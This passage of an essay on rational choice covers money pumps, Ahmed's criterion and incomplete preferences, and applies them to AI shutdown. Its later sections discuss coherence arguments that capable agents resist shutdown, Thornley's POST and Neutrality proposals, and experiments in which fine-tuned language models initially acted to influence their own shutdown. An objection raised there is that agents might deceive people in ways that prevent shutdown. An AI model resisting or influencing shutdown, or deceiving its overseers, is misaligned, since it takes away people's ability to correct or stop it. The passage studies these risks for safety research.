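The agent has a again and is 2¢ poorer. The trader needed to have c available but never had to part with it, and can repeat the two steps.

Some agents break α but can't be pumped this way. Luce and Raiffa's diner switches from fish to steak when he hears that the restaurant serves frog's legs, which he takes as a sign of a good kitchen. If the waiter then says they have run out, the diner still knows that the kitchen is good, so he won't pay to go back to fish. An agent that minimizes its largest regret is vulnerable if it measures regret only against the options still on offer. If the agent still counts c after the trader withdraws it, the agent keeps b.

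An agent that knows the trader's plan can avoid the two-step pump. It sees that taking b will leave it with a and 2¢ less, so it does better to keep a from the start. But the trader can make a different offer, modelled on the pump of Gustafsson and Rabinowicz. The agent can either pay 1¢ to keep a and end the matter, or go on to a free choice from a, b and c. It foresees that it would take b from the three. Between b and a minus 1¢, it prefers a minus 1¢, so it pays to keep a when it could have kept it for free.

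But an agent that can bind itself to take a from the full menu has no reason to pay. Even without binding itself, an agent might consider everything it could still obtain at the first step, including c, and conclude that it should choose b. It would then decline to pay and take b without regret. So whether the agent pays depends on whether its menu at the first step contains the outcomes it predicts or all the outcomes it could reach.

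### Ahmed's criterion

The philosopher Arif Ahmed takes the second view in *Rational choice*. He wants a definition of rationality that gives irrational people a reason to change, one they can appreciate by their own lights. For a decision tree T, let T* be the set of all outcomes that some sequence of choices would reach. Let C*(T) be the outcomes that the agent may reach by following its own choice function, which now covers choices between branches as well as between outcomes. The agent is rational if and only if, for every tree T,

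C*(T) ⊆ C(T*).

In words, every path the agent allows itself must end in an outcome it would have accepted when choosing from all the outcomes available at the start.

One of Ahmed's examples is a drinker who takes the larger of any two amounts of wine but would choose exactly one glass if she could pick from all amounts. At a party she can refuse the first glass, or accept it and then decide about a second. If she accepts the first she will also take the second, so she ends up with none or two. Before the party she would welcome the host's offer to limit her to one glass. She could have stopped at one glass without the limit, so it protects her only from her own choices.

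This definition restricts what an agent may choose from menus of outcomes, whatever it does at earlier branches. Call a collection of menus an exact cover of M if together they contain all the options in M and nothing else. Ahmed's condition is:

*For every menu M and every exact cover K of M, at least one menu k in K satisfies C(k) ⊆ C(M).*

If the condition fails for some cover, we can build a tree in which each menu in the cover is a branch. Whichever branch the agent takes, it may then choose something it would not have accepted from M. Conversely, if the condition holds, the agent can always find a branch that leads only to acceptable outcomes, and Ahmed proves this for trees of any finite depth.

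He tests the condition on five choice functions over three options. The column for γ follows from the choices he lists.

| | {a, b} | {b, c} | {a, c} | {a, b, c} | α | β | γ | Meets the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ | a | b | c | a, b | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C₂ | a, b | c | a, c | a, c | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| C₃ | a | b | a, c | a, b | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| C₄ | a | b | c | a | No | Yes | Yes | No |
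| C₅ | a, b | b | a | a | Yes | No | No | No |

C₁ and C₄ both match Mr S's circular preferences, where a is the full professorship, b the associate and c the assistant. They differ only in what he would accept when all three jobs are open. Under C₄ he would accept only the full professorship. If he must first narrow the options to either full and assistant or associate and assistant, he will end up as an assistant professor in the first case and an associate professor in the second, so he can't get the job he wanted. Under C₁ he would also accept the associate professorship, so he can pick the second pair and end up with a job he finds acceptable.

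The comparison depends on a point Levy also makes, that preferences between pairs do not determine what an agent should choose from three options. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if some of its members are still worth choosing when all are available, and vicious if none are. Ahmed's condition requires more than a permissible choice from the full menu, since C₄ allows one and still fails the condition.

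C₂ has the same pattern as the choices of the job applicant who could not compare teaching with law, so she passes too. Ahmed applies this pattern to a moral problem. Two children are about to be crushed, and you can save one or both by letting your arms be crushed. Many people think that if your only options were to save one child or do nothing, you may do either. If you could also save both with the same injury to yourself, they think you may still do nothing, but it would be wrong to save only one. These judgements break β, but on Ahmed's account it is not irrational to choose by them.

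The condition requires γ. Suppose x is acceptable in each of several menus. Those menus exactly cover their union, so for at least one of them, every option acceptable in it is also acceptable in the union, including x. α and β together are sufficient for the condition. In any exact cover of M, some menu k contains an option x that is acceptable in M. By α, x is acceptable in k, and by β, every other option acceptable in k is also acceptable in M. But C₁, C₂ and C₃ show that neither α nor β is necessary, and C₁ also shows that transitivity is not necessary.

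Ahmed's agent can also avoid Rabinowicz's pump. Suppose that, choosing from the four final positions in the dean's scheme, Mr S would be willing to take any except the last, a full professorship less 3¢. He could end up with that position only if he accepts on the first morning, so he refuses. Whatever he does afterwards, he ends with a position he would have been willing to take at the start.

Gustafsson discusses a similar policy under the name of self-regulation and rejects it. In the pump where Mr S can pay at the start, he knows that he will become an associate professor if he does not pay, and he would rather pay. Gustafsson thinks Mr S should compare the results he expects. Ahmed thinks Mr S should ask which results are acceptable given everything he could have, and that nobody could persuade him not to. Gustafsson's reasoning is natural if Mr S cannot influence his later choices.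 But following it would mean paying for a position that he would reject if he looked at all the possibilities together, so it is unlikely to convince him that his own aims require him to pay.

Ahmed's criterion is weak because an agent that would accept any of the three options from the full menu meets it regardless of its choices from pairs. Of the 189 possible choice functions on three options, 81 meet the criterion, and 27 of those accept all three options from the full menu. By comparison, 13 of the 189 come from a complete and transitive ranking.

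### Agents that accept exactly one option

C₄ is the only single-valued function in Ahmed's table, and it fails. His condition gives no extra freedom to any agent that permits exactly one option from every menu.

Suppose x is the only acceptable option in S. Let T be a smaller menu drawn from S that contains x, and let R be S without x. Together, T and R contain exactly the options in S, so they are an exact cover of S. By Ahmed's condition, the agent must choose x from T or from R. R does not contain x, so the agent must choose x from T, as α requires.

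A single-valued choice function satisfies α exactly when its choices come from a single ranking. With three options, only six such functions satisfy it. The argument requires only that S have one acceptable option, so it also applies to agents that accept several options from other menus. Ahmed tolerates violations of α only when the agent would accept more than one option from the larger menu.

The agent in the first table takes b from {a, b, c}, but it takes a from both {a, b} and {a, c}, which together contain the same three options. If it has to choose between these two smaller menus first, it will end up with a, although it would have taken b from the full menu.

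Ahmed's criterion shows that the agent's choice from the full menu and its choices from the pairs cannot both guide it through this tree. The agent could resolve this conflict by changing either. One might reply that no harm is done, since the agent prefers a to b when only those two are available, but the criterion identifies the conflict without implying that b is really better.

The agent could also avoid exploitation by remembering its earlier options. Ahmed's choice function assigns the same choice to the same remaining tree, whatever came before, which is a form of separability. An agent that remembers that c was available might choose b from {a, b} and get what it wanted. Its choices would then depend on earlier options as well as the current menu, so it would no longer have a choice function defined on menus alone.

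The polite guest fails the condition for a similar reason. Suppose there are two apples, and her host asks her to decide first which one should go back to the kitchen. Whichever she sends back, one apple remains, and she leaves it, although she would have taken one from the full basket. Her choices break γ, so she fails the condition even if she would accept either apple from the full basket.

Unlike the agent in the first table, she can defend her choices, because once an apple has gone back, the host is offering her the last apple, which she never wanted. Ahmed's condition assumes that an outcome is the same however the agent reaches it. If we describe the apples more fully, she satisfies the condition.

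### When outcomes are uncertain

So far, the agents have known where each path leads. In an appendix, Ahmed extends the definition to trees in which chance events occur along the way. Following a plan then produces a gamble, which assigns a prize to each possible state of the world. The agent is rational if every gamble it may end up with is one it would have accepted from all the gambles available at the start.

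An agent without exact probabilities that follows E-admissibility breaks γ, so it fails Ahmed's condition. In the earlier example, it accepts c, a sure 0.4, when the only other option is gamble a or gamble b, but not when both gambles are available. If it must first decide whether to choose between a and c or between b and c, it may end up with c.

The agent can avoid this by tossing a coin to pick the branch and then taking a or b. But it has to stick to this plan, because once b is out of reach, its beliefs no longer favour a over c. The failure therefore counts against following E-admissibility separately at every step. It does not show that imprecise beliefs are irrational, since the maximality rule accepts all three options in this example and passes. It also does not show that the agent would pay for something it could have kept.

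Ahmed's tolerance of other violations may not carry over to uncertain outcomes either. He shows that the extended definition requires something close to one of Leonard Savage's principles. Suppose an agent will get one prize if it rains and another if it stays dry. If the agent prefers x to y as the rain prize when the dry-weather prize is z, it must not prefer y to x as the rain prize when the dry-weather prize is w. An agent with both preferences would face the same choice between x and y in either case once it rained, and whichever it took would frustrate one of those preferences.

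Ahmed finds it odd that his definition requires this less obvious principle and apparently not transitivity, though he leaves the question of transitivity under uncertainty open. One of Gustafsson's money pumps suggests that circular preferences are harder to defend under uncertainty. Suppose Mr S holds a ticket that gives him each of the three jobs with equal probability. He can pay 1¢ to keep the ticket and hear no more offers. If he doesn't pay, the draw takes place, and the dean then offers to charge him 2¢ to exchange the job he has drawn for the one he prefers to it.

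Mr S would accept that exchange whatever he drew. If he refuses to pay at the start, he therefore has the same chance of each job as before but ends up 2¢ poorer, so he does better to pay 1¢ at the start. He pays either way, although he could have kept the ticket and whatever job it brought him without paying anything. Self-regulation cannot help because, with the free ticket available, he would choose neither of the gambles he can expect to get. For the same reason, he fails Ahmed's extended test, provided the draw does not change his preferences between the jobs.

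## Must a capable artificial agent satisfy the conditions?

Money pumps and Ahmed's criterion concern what rationality requires. Some AI safety researchers have used similar arguments to predict how advanced artificial agents will behave, whatever their designers intend. An agent follows a dominated strategy if another available strategy would be better for it in some respect it cares about and worse in none. These researchers argue that any agent that does not act as an expected-utility maximizer is liable to follow dominated strategies, and that a sufficiently advanced agent will avoid them. On this argument, such an agent will maximize expected utility and therefore satisfy α and β.

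*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) cites versions of this argument by Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The argument's conclusion worries safety researchers because an agent can pursue most goals better while it is running, so one that maximizes expected utility will often have a reason to resist shutdown.

### What the theorems assume

People who make this argument often cite "coherence theorems" as proof of its first premise. Thornley objected in 2023 that no such theorems exist. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences between gambles fit expected utility exactly when they are complete and transitive and satisfy independence and continuity. Their theorem does not involve losses or dominated strategies. Dutch book theorems do concern sure losses, but they restrict an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. The complete class theorem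 in statistics comes closest. It shows that the undominated policies are those that maximize expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the possible circumstances, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

Completeness therefore needs its own argument, which must come first because Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for the other conditions assume it. An agent can have to choose and still have incomplete preferences. The job applicant who could not compare teaching with law had to choose, but an extra £2,000 did not make her prefer teaching, as it would have if she had been indifferent. If an agent has no preference between two options, and still has none after one is slightly improved, there is a gap in its preferences.

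### Trading with a gap

Suppose an artificial agent has the job applicant's preferences and holds the offer of the £42,000 teaching post. It can exchange this offer for the law job, and the law job for the £40,000 teaching post. Neither exchange goes against its preferences, so it may make both and end up with a worse version of what it started with. Writers call this a single-souring money pump.

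Unlike the pumps against circular preferences, this one permits a loss but doesn't force it. Thornley proposes a rule that the agent never takes an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Once the agent has turned down the £42,000 post, it can't accept the £40,000 one, so it stays with the law job. It loses nothing by following the rule, since it doesn't prefer the £40,000 post to the law job.

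The rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it looks ahead. Suppose turning down x leads to a choice between y and z. If the rule excluded y, and the agent liked z less than y, then both would be worse than x, so an agent that looked ahead would have kept x.

The same rule would protect the agent in the first table from the trader who adds and removes c. But after exchanging a for b, the agent would have to refuse to buy a back, although it prefers a to b when only those two are available. An agent with circular preferences faces the same difficulty. The rule is therefore a much better defence of gaps, which break β, than of choices that break α.

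John Wentworth had proposed another rule for agents with gaps, which was to trade only for something they prefer to what they have. This blocks the souring pump, but an agent that holds the £40,000 post will refuse to exchange it for the law job, even if it could then exchange the law job for the £42,000 post. Wentworth and David Lorell later argued that such an agent would do better to commit in advance to certain trades, and that these commitments would in effect complete its preferences. Thornley replied that an agent that looks ahead doesn't need to commit, because it can foresee the second trade and take the law job in order to get the £42,000 post.

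Wentworth responded that real agents seldom know which offers will follow, but an agent can allow for this uncertainty. If there is a 50 per cent chance of the second offer, and the agent would accept it with probability p, taking the law job is a gamble that yields the £42,000 post with probability p/2 and the law job otherwise. The agent may be unable to compare this gamble with the £40,000 post, but neither choice is dominated.

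The case for completing preferences is better when the agent does not look ahead but a designer or training process shapes its preferences beforehand. Let A and B be options the agent cannot compare, and let A+ and B+ be improved versions of them. In some situations, choosing B would have led to an offer of A+, and in others, choosing A would have led to an offer of B+. The agent picks A with probability p.

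If the two situations are equally common, the agent misses an improvement with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is, so a preference between A and B would not help. If the first situation occurs 60 per cent of the time, the probability is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), which falls to 0.4 if the agent always picks B. Training that penalized missed improvements would then push the agent towards a fixed preference for B.

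An agent can face pressure towards complete preferences, but the strength of that pressure depends on which trades it encounters. The research group AI Impacts similarly holds that coherence arguments in general imply some pressure towards coherence but don't establish how much. Thornley also concedes that an agent may have no reason to protect the gaps in its preferences. Agents normally have a reason to keep their preferences, since with different ones they would choose things they now like less, but filling a gap need not have that effect.

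### Remembering what is no longer available

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, formalizes the rule as Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each step, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable among those still open to it and picks any that was not worse than another such plan at an earlier step. The agent's preferences need not be complete or even transitive, but no cycle of weak preferences may contain a strict one. Petersen proves that when outcomes are certain, such an agent always ends with something it would have accepted from everything available at the start, and he extends the result to uncertain outcomes.

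This is what Ahmed's criterion demands, but memory gives Petersen's agent more freedom. In the souring pump, an agent without memory can meet the criterion only by keeping the £42,000 post, because if it exchanged that post for the law job, it might then accept the £40,000 one. Petersen's agent can also safely take the law job.

The result also depends on comparing whole plans. Petersen starts from a rule for single choices that discards every option worse than another, and then every option as good as a discarded one. Suppose x and y are equally good, z is better than y, and the agent cannot compare x with z. It accepts x from {x, y} and from {x, z}, but from all three it accepts only z, which breaks γ. If it must first choose between z and the pair {x, y}, and it compares z only with the x it expects to pick later, it may end up with x. Dynamic Strong Maximality prevents this by comparing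 whole plans. The problem cannot arise if preferences are transitive, because z would then be better than x.

The agent's choice can therefore depend on options it no longer has. If it starts with a choice between the law job and the £40,000 post, it may take either. If it has just given up the £42,000 post, it must take the law job. The menu is the same in both cases, so this is history dependence, not menu dependence.

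The agent's preferences among plans have neither kind of dependence. It starts with three plans, which end in the £42,000 post, the law job and the £40,000 post. It may follow either of the first two, because no available plan is better, and its later choices carry out the plan. An observer who recorded only the last step would see that the agent sometimes accepts the £40,000 post in some cases and always refuses it in others. She could find the cause by giving the same final choice to two copies of the agent, only one of which had already given up the £42,000 post.

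Gustafsson would object that a rational agent ignores options it can no longer choose. Thornley thinks the objection matters little for design. If engineers can build an agent that makes a plan and sticks to it, money pumps give that agent no reason to complete its preferences, whether or not philosophers call it rational.

Wentworth raised a more practical objection in the comments on Petersen's article. He argued that once the agent has picked a plan, it acts as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. If one plan ends with people pressing a shutdown button and another ends with the button unpressed, the agent might pick one at random and then work to bring about that outcome. Petersen replied that picking a plan does not create a preference. An agent that took B the first time might take A+ if it were offered A, A+ and B again.

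Unexpected offers can still narrow the agent's choices. If it gives up the £42,000 post for the law job and is then unexpectedly offered the £40,000 post, it has to refuse. Petersen proves that when comparability is transitive, at least one option from each group of mutually comparable options stays open. This answers the worry that all the gaps in its preferences will disappear, but Wentworth was worried about what the agent does after it picks a plan. Petersen agrees that having several acceptable plans is not enough to make an agent safe to shut down.

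### Agents with no stake in when they shut down

Some designers want gaps because an agent with complete preferences can easily acquire a reason to avoid or seek shutdown. If such an agent has no preference between a long period of operation and a short one, it must value the two exactly equally. A slight improvement to the long period then gives it a reason to avoid shutdown, and a slight improvement to the short one gives it a reason to seek shutdown. An agent with a gap between the two can still have no preference after either improvement.

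Thornley proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is a possible course of the agent's whole operation, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. An agent that satisfies POST has preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. Under Thornley's definition, an agent prefers x to y if it always picks x over y, and lacks a preference if it picks between them at random.

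Let s be a short trajectory, l a long one and l+ a better long one. The agent may take either option from {s, l} and either from {s, l+}, but it takes only l+ from {l, l+}. From all three it may take s or l+. This is the job applicant's pattern, so α and γ hold and β fails. If the agent chooses a short or long trajectory with equal probability, it picks s and l equally often from {s, l}. When l+ is added, it still picks s half the time, but it picks l+ the other half and never picks l. Its choices thus violate menu invariance, although its preferences between pairs stay fixed.

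*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) lists menu-independent preferences among the assumptions of one of Thornley's theorems about shutdown. Thornley's proposal avoids the theorems by giving up completeness, so it can keep that assumption.

An agent that chose at random between resisting and allowing shutdown would not be safe. Thornley answers that a competent agent outside the laboratory never chooses between options that make it certain how long it will run before shutdown. Each of its actions leaves some chance of every length of time, so it chooses between gambles.

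| Action | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% chance, 1 paperclip | 10% chance, 3 paperclips | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 10% chance, 0 paperclips | 90% chance, 2 paperclips | 1.8 |

An agent that maximized expected paperclips would resist shutdown. But for each trajectory length taken separately, allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip. Resisting sacrifices that paperclip only to shift probability from the short trajectory to the long one. Thornley argues that a competent agent will not give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference between them, just as someone who likes five ice-cream flavours equally would not bribe the seller to bias a wheel that picks one. The resulting condition, which he calls Neutrality, is that the agent never makes a sacrifice to shift probability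 between lengths.

To extend POST from trajectories to gambles, Thornley also assumes that the agent's preferences contain no cycles. So the proposal drops one standard condition but depends on another.

Neutrality prevents resistance only if resisting uses some of the agent's resources, and Thornley thinks it almost always does, even if only time or energy. One exception is an agent that happens to build its factory on top of the shutdown button. Another arises if surviving an attempt to resist would be evidence that the agent is powerful, and so could make many more paperclips. Neutrality would then permit resistance, but Thornley expects the agent to devote as few resources to it as possible. In his example, the least demanding form of resistance raises the agent's chance of reaching the second step from 10 to 10.01 per cent.

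A commenter on *The shutdown problem*, an earlier statement of the proposal, doubts that such cases are marginal. An agent that reasons separately about each length must take some very unlikely situations seriously, such as people leaving it running after it has behaved terribly. Deceiving people may also look useful for some lengths, and may prevent shutdown as a side effect. The objection is serious because Neutrality rules out accepting a loss in order to survive, but not actions that serve the agent's other aims and happen to prolong its operation.

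### Training agents to choose between lengths at random

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested a way to train such agents in gridworlds, small grids in which an agent moves around collecting coins. In their main example, a run lasts four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The agent plays a series of runs in the same grid, and its reward for a coin of value c in run i is

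λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here n is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect at that length. The constant λ is 0.9. With two lengths, the agent's reward in the second run is multiplied by about 0.95 if it repeats its first choice and by about 1.05 if it switches.

The agent cannot tell which run it is in, so it cannot alternate between lengths. The best policy is provably to give each length an equal chance and collect as much as possible at whichever length results. The training thus depends on the agent forgetting, which is compatible with the memory needed for the rule against money pumps as long as the agent forgets only between runs.

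After 131,072 runs, the researchers scored agents on neutrality and usefulness. The neutrality score is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 for an even split between two lengths and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the share of available coins the agent collects, given the length it chose. Agents trained with this reward scored 0.99 on neutrality and 0.90 on usefulness. Agents trained with an ordinary reward nearly always pressed the button, and scored 0.20 on neutrality and 0.94 on usefulness.

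Designers may not know m outside a gridworld, so Thornley and colleagues left it out in another grid and varied the value of one coin while keeping the other at 1. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10. That is a loose standard, since a split of 89 to 11 gives an entropy of 0.5.

These experiments trained a separate agent for each grid, so they do not show a single agent with the pattern that breaks β. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks across 976 grids and tested them on 200 with new designs. With the two training algorithms, neutrality on the test grids was 0.75 and 0.77. Usefulness was 11 and 18 per cent higher than for agents trained with an ordinary reward, perhaps because random choice made the networks less likely to overfit the training grids.

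*Towards shutdownable agents*, a later account of this work, reports results from fine-tuning two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each of the 2,048 training prompts offered two short trajectories and two long ones, with one good and one bad option of each length. On 500 prompts about new kinds of task, Qwen's average probability of choosing a long trajectory fell from 0.995 to 0.487, and Llama's fell from 0.789 to 0.502. Both models almost always avoided the bad options.

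In a harder test, the researchers checked whether this training also produced Neutrality, which they had not trained directly. In another 500 prompts, the model could make a longer run more likely. Doing so raised its expected score but lowered its score at each run length, as in the paperclip example.

| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown, before and after training | Share of prompts where influencing was the likeliest choice, before and after |
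|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.62, 0.30 | 0.59, 0.01 |
| Llama | 0.42, 0.23 | 0.53, 0.00 |

Added randomness cannot explain the change, because it would have moved both models' probabilities towards 0.5. Qwen's fell past 0.5, and Llama's started below 0.5 and fell further. But Neutrality requires a probability of zero, and a model that sampled its answers would still influence its shutdown in about a quarter of cases. Llama also became more broadly reluctant to influence shutdown than intended, even when doing so would have improved its score at every length. Qwen behaved more as the theory predicts. It favoured influence when this improved its score at each length, and was close to indifferent when influence left those scores unchanged.

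### What neutrality costs

Thorstad questions whether such agents are needed and whether their drawbacks are acceptable. He argues that Thornley's theorem about shutdown leaves out what happens when people ask an agent to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An artificial agent might likewise prefer to keep running but prefer to stop when asked, because it respects the request or because the request is evidence that continuing would be harmful. Thornley's theorem assumes that an agent does not care whether it interferes with the shutdown button, apart from the consequences, and Thorstad thinks an agent that respects people's wishes would care. This weakens the case that shutdown resistance is likely, but Thornley offers POST as a safeguard in case training fails to produce that respect.

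One objection to POST agents is that they ignore a real benefit of running longer. Thorstad considers a gridworld in which an agent has two steps but can press a button to gain three more. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins. A perfectly neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many extra coins the longer run would offer. Its usefulness score is still perfect, because the score compares the coins it collected only with those it could have collected at the length it chose.

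Thorstad compares a POST agent's reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes. Whether or not you go to jail, you would rather have kept the money. The argument ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley had anticipated such a comparison. The tax argument fails because you prefer paying and staying free to keeping the money and going to jail. A POST agent has no corresponding preference for a longer run. It therefore makes no mistake judged by its own preferences, but its user may well prefer the longer run and be worse off because the agent does not.

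How much the user loses depends on how the agent values each length. Thornley gives an example in which an agent can add $1 to a user's account now or wait and add $3 at the next step, with a 1 per cent chance of shutdown in between. Neutrality is compatible with either choice, since taking the money now is better if shutdown comes early and waiting is better if it comes late. Under a stronger condition, Neutrality+, the agent adds up the value of each action across the possible lengths without weighting the lengths by probability. If a dollar counts the same at every length, taking the money now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and waiting scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent waits.

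If waiting brought only $1.50, however, the agent would take the $1 now, although waiting has an expected value of about $1.49. Designers could correct this case by training the agent to count value in the longer run more than twice as heavily. But weights fixed in training will not suit every situation the agent meets later. If the weights changed with the agent's influence over its shutdown, the agent would again have a reason to resist shutdown.

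## How can the conditions be tested on an agent whose answers vary?

A language model usually draws its answers at random, so it may take a from {a, b} on one call and b on the next. If we counted everything it ever took as acceptable, every option might end up acceptable in every menu, and the agent would then satisfy all the conditions trivially. To test such an agent, we need conditions on P(x, S), the probability that it takes x from the menu S.

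One approach turns the probabilities back into a choice function, using the earlier rule that accepts any option picked at least a fraction λ as often as the most frequent one. In *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023) check at every value of λ whether a transitive, possibly incomplete preference relation could account for the acceptable options. In one of their examples, an agent takes x over y 80 per cent of the time, y over z two thirds of the time and z over x two thirds of the time. Offered all three, it takes x and z with probability 6/13 each and y with probability 1/13.

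| Value of λ | What the choice function looks like | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/6 | Every option is acceptable in every menu | Passes |
| Above 1/6, up to 1/4 | y is acceptable in both its pairs but not in the full menu | Breaks γ |
| Above 1/4, up to 1/2 | x beats y, and z is comparable with neither | Passes |
| Above 1/2 | x beats y, y beats z and z beats x | Cycle |

The agent passes for 5/12 of the possible threshold values, and Ok and Tserenjigmid use this share as an index of its rationality. A tester who used only one threshold could have found that the agent passes or that it fails, depending on the threshold.

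### Transitivity as a condition on rates

Most tests put conditions directly on p(x, y), the probability that the agent takes x from {x, y}. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) treats x as weakly preferred to y when p(x, y) is at least 1/2. *Weak stochastic transitivity* is ordinary transitivity for this relation: if p(x, y) and p(y, z) are both at least 1/2, so is p(x, z). Under the same condition, *strong stochastic transitivity* requires p(x, z) to be at least as large as the larger of p(x, y) and p(y, z).

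Suppose an agent chooses x over y at a rate of 0.7, y over z at 0.7 and x over z at 0.55. These rates satisfy the weak condition, because 0.55 is above one half, but not the strong one, because 0.55 is below 0.7. They also fail an intermediate version, moderate stochastic transitivity, which requires the rate for x over z to be at least the smaller of the other two rates.

The strong condition makes sense if the agent places every option on a single scale and chooses more reliably when the gap between two options is wider. As *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) explains, the gap between x and z must then be at least as wide as the gap between x and y or the gap between y and z. The condition can fail when options differ in several ways. Ok and Tserenjigmid retell Tversky's story of a traveller who would toss a coin between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome. She always prefers a Paris trip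 with $1 off to the same trip at full price, but she would still toss a coin between the cheaper Paris trip and Rome. Strong transitivity would require her to choose the cheaper Paris trip over Rome every time.

Her choices follow the same pattern as those of the job applicant who could not compare teaching with law. She fails even the weak condition, because full-price Paris ties with Rome and Rome ties with discounted Paris, but she never chooses full-price Paris over discounted Paris. She passes a slightly looser version, which applies only when the first two rates are above one half. The difference matters for Thornley's POST agents, whose designers train them to choose at random between short and long trajectories. Under Tversky's definition, a tester would record such an agent as intransitive even if it behaved as its designers intended.

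### Cycles from mixed rankings

Suppose that on each call an agent uses one of three rankings, each with probability one third.

| Ranking | a over b | b over c | c over a |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | Yes | Yes | No |
| b, c, a | No | Yes | Yes |
| c, a, b | Yes | No | Yes |

An agent's pooled answers can form a cycle even when each answer came from a transitive ranking. For example, the agent might choose a over b, b over c and c over a, each 2/3 of the time. This could happen if a tester pooled answers from three users, or from one model asked to play three characters.

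A mixture of transitive rankings can explain only mild cycles. No ranking of three options can agree with all of "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a", so in any mixture the rates of these three choices add up to at most 2. Rates of 0.7 each would add up to 2.1, which no mixture could produce. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, use an equivalent form of this limit, the triangle inequality p(a, b) + p(b, c) − p(a, c) ≤ 1. With up to five options, pairwise choice rates fit some mixture exactly when every triple satisfies this inequality.

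An agent can also pass weak stochastic transitivity and fail the triangle inequality. If it chooses a over b at a rate of 0.9, b over c at 0.9 and a over c at 0.55, there is no cycle, but 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.55 = 1.25, which exceeds the inequality's limit of 1. A tester who wants to know whether the agent has one stable ranking with some noise or switches between several should therefore check both conditions.

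Tversky's experiment shows how hard it can be to tell intransitive preferences from a mixture of transitive rankings. He offered students pairs of gambles in which a slightly higher chance of winning went with a slightly lower prize. He expected some students to ignore small differences in the odds and choose the larger prize, but to consider the odds when they differed a lot. One student chose a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e at rates of 0.75, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.85, but chose e over a at a rate of 0.85. Tversky's test rejected weak stochastic transitivity for this student and four of the other seven. But this student's five rates add up to 4.10, and a mixture of transitive rankings can produce a sum of at most 4. With 20 choices per pair, the excess could easily be sampling error.

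Whether mixing rankings makes an agent inconsistent depends on where the rankings come from. If they belong to different users, nobody has been inconsistent. If one agent changes its ranking from call to call under the same instructions, Ok and Tserenjigmid judge it by how well the rankings fit together. Some mixtures count as fully rational on their measure, but they would call a politician inconsistent for tossing a coin before each speech to decide whether to speak as a staunch Republican or a socialist. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applies the mixture model to people with brain injuries whose rankings seem to change from one choice to the next. A tester can often find the source of the rankings by grouping the answers by user, character and wording and looking for a cycle within each group.

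### Regularity and Luce's axiom

The conditions so far concern pairs of options, but to detect menu dependence, we have to compare the same options across menus of different sizes. *Regularity* requires that adding options to a menu never raises the probability of choosing an option that was already there: if x is in S and S is part of T, then P(x, T) ≤ P(x, S). For an agent whose answers never vary, regularity is the same as condition α.

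In the camera experiment described earlier, adding the third camera raised the 9-megapixel camera's share, which breaks regularity. Simonson and Tversky also reported that a brand's market share can rise when a new brand appears. A mixture of fixed rankings cannot produce such a rise unless the mixture changes with the menu. A clear failure of regularity is therefore better evidence of menu dependence than a mild cycle is of intransitivity.

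*Luce's axiom*, which Duncan Luce proposed in the 1950s, is stricter. It requires the ratio of two options' probabilities to be the same in every menu that contains both. When every option has some chance of being chosen, this is equivalent to giving each option x a fixed positive value v(x) and choosing x with probability v(x) divided by the total value of the menu. Luce called his axiom a "canon of probabilistic rationality". *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) supports this description by proving that the axiom combines two requirements. The options that have any chance of being chosen must satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference, and the agent must randomize among them consistently from one menu to another.

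A POST agent that chooses between trajectory lengths at random satisfies regularity but violates Luce's axiom. When a better long trajectory is added to a menu of one short and one long trajectory, the agent still chooses the short one with probability one half, but its probability of choosing the original long one falls from one half to zero. Neither original option becomes more likely, so regularity holds, but the ratio of their probabilities changes from 1:1 to 1:0, which Luce's axiom rules out.

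This agent also breaks β, so satisfying regularity at one set of rates does not guarantee the standard conditions. *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (2025) considers agents that first narrow the menu to some acceptable options and then choose among those by Luce's formula. It shows that the first step satisfies α and β exactly when the resulting probabilities would satisfy regularity for every assignment of values to the options.

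### The clone test

Suppose an agent chooses A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. We then add an exact copy of B. Luce's axiom keeps the probabilities of A and B in the ratio 3:2, and the copy should be as likely to be chosen as B, so the three probabilities are in the ratio 3:2:2.

| | A | B | Copy of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the copy | 0.6 | 0.4 | not available |
| Luce's axiom | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
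| Elimination by aspects | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

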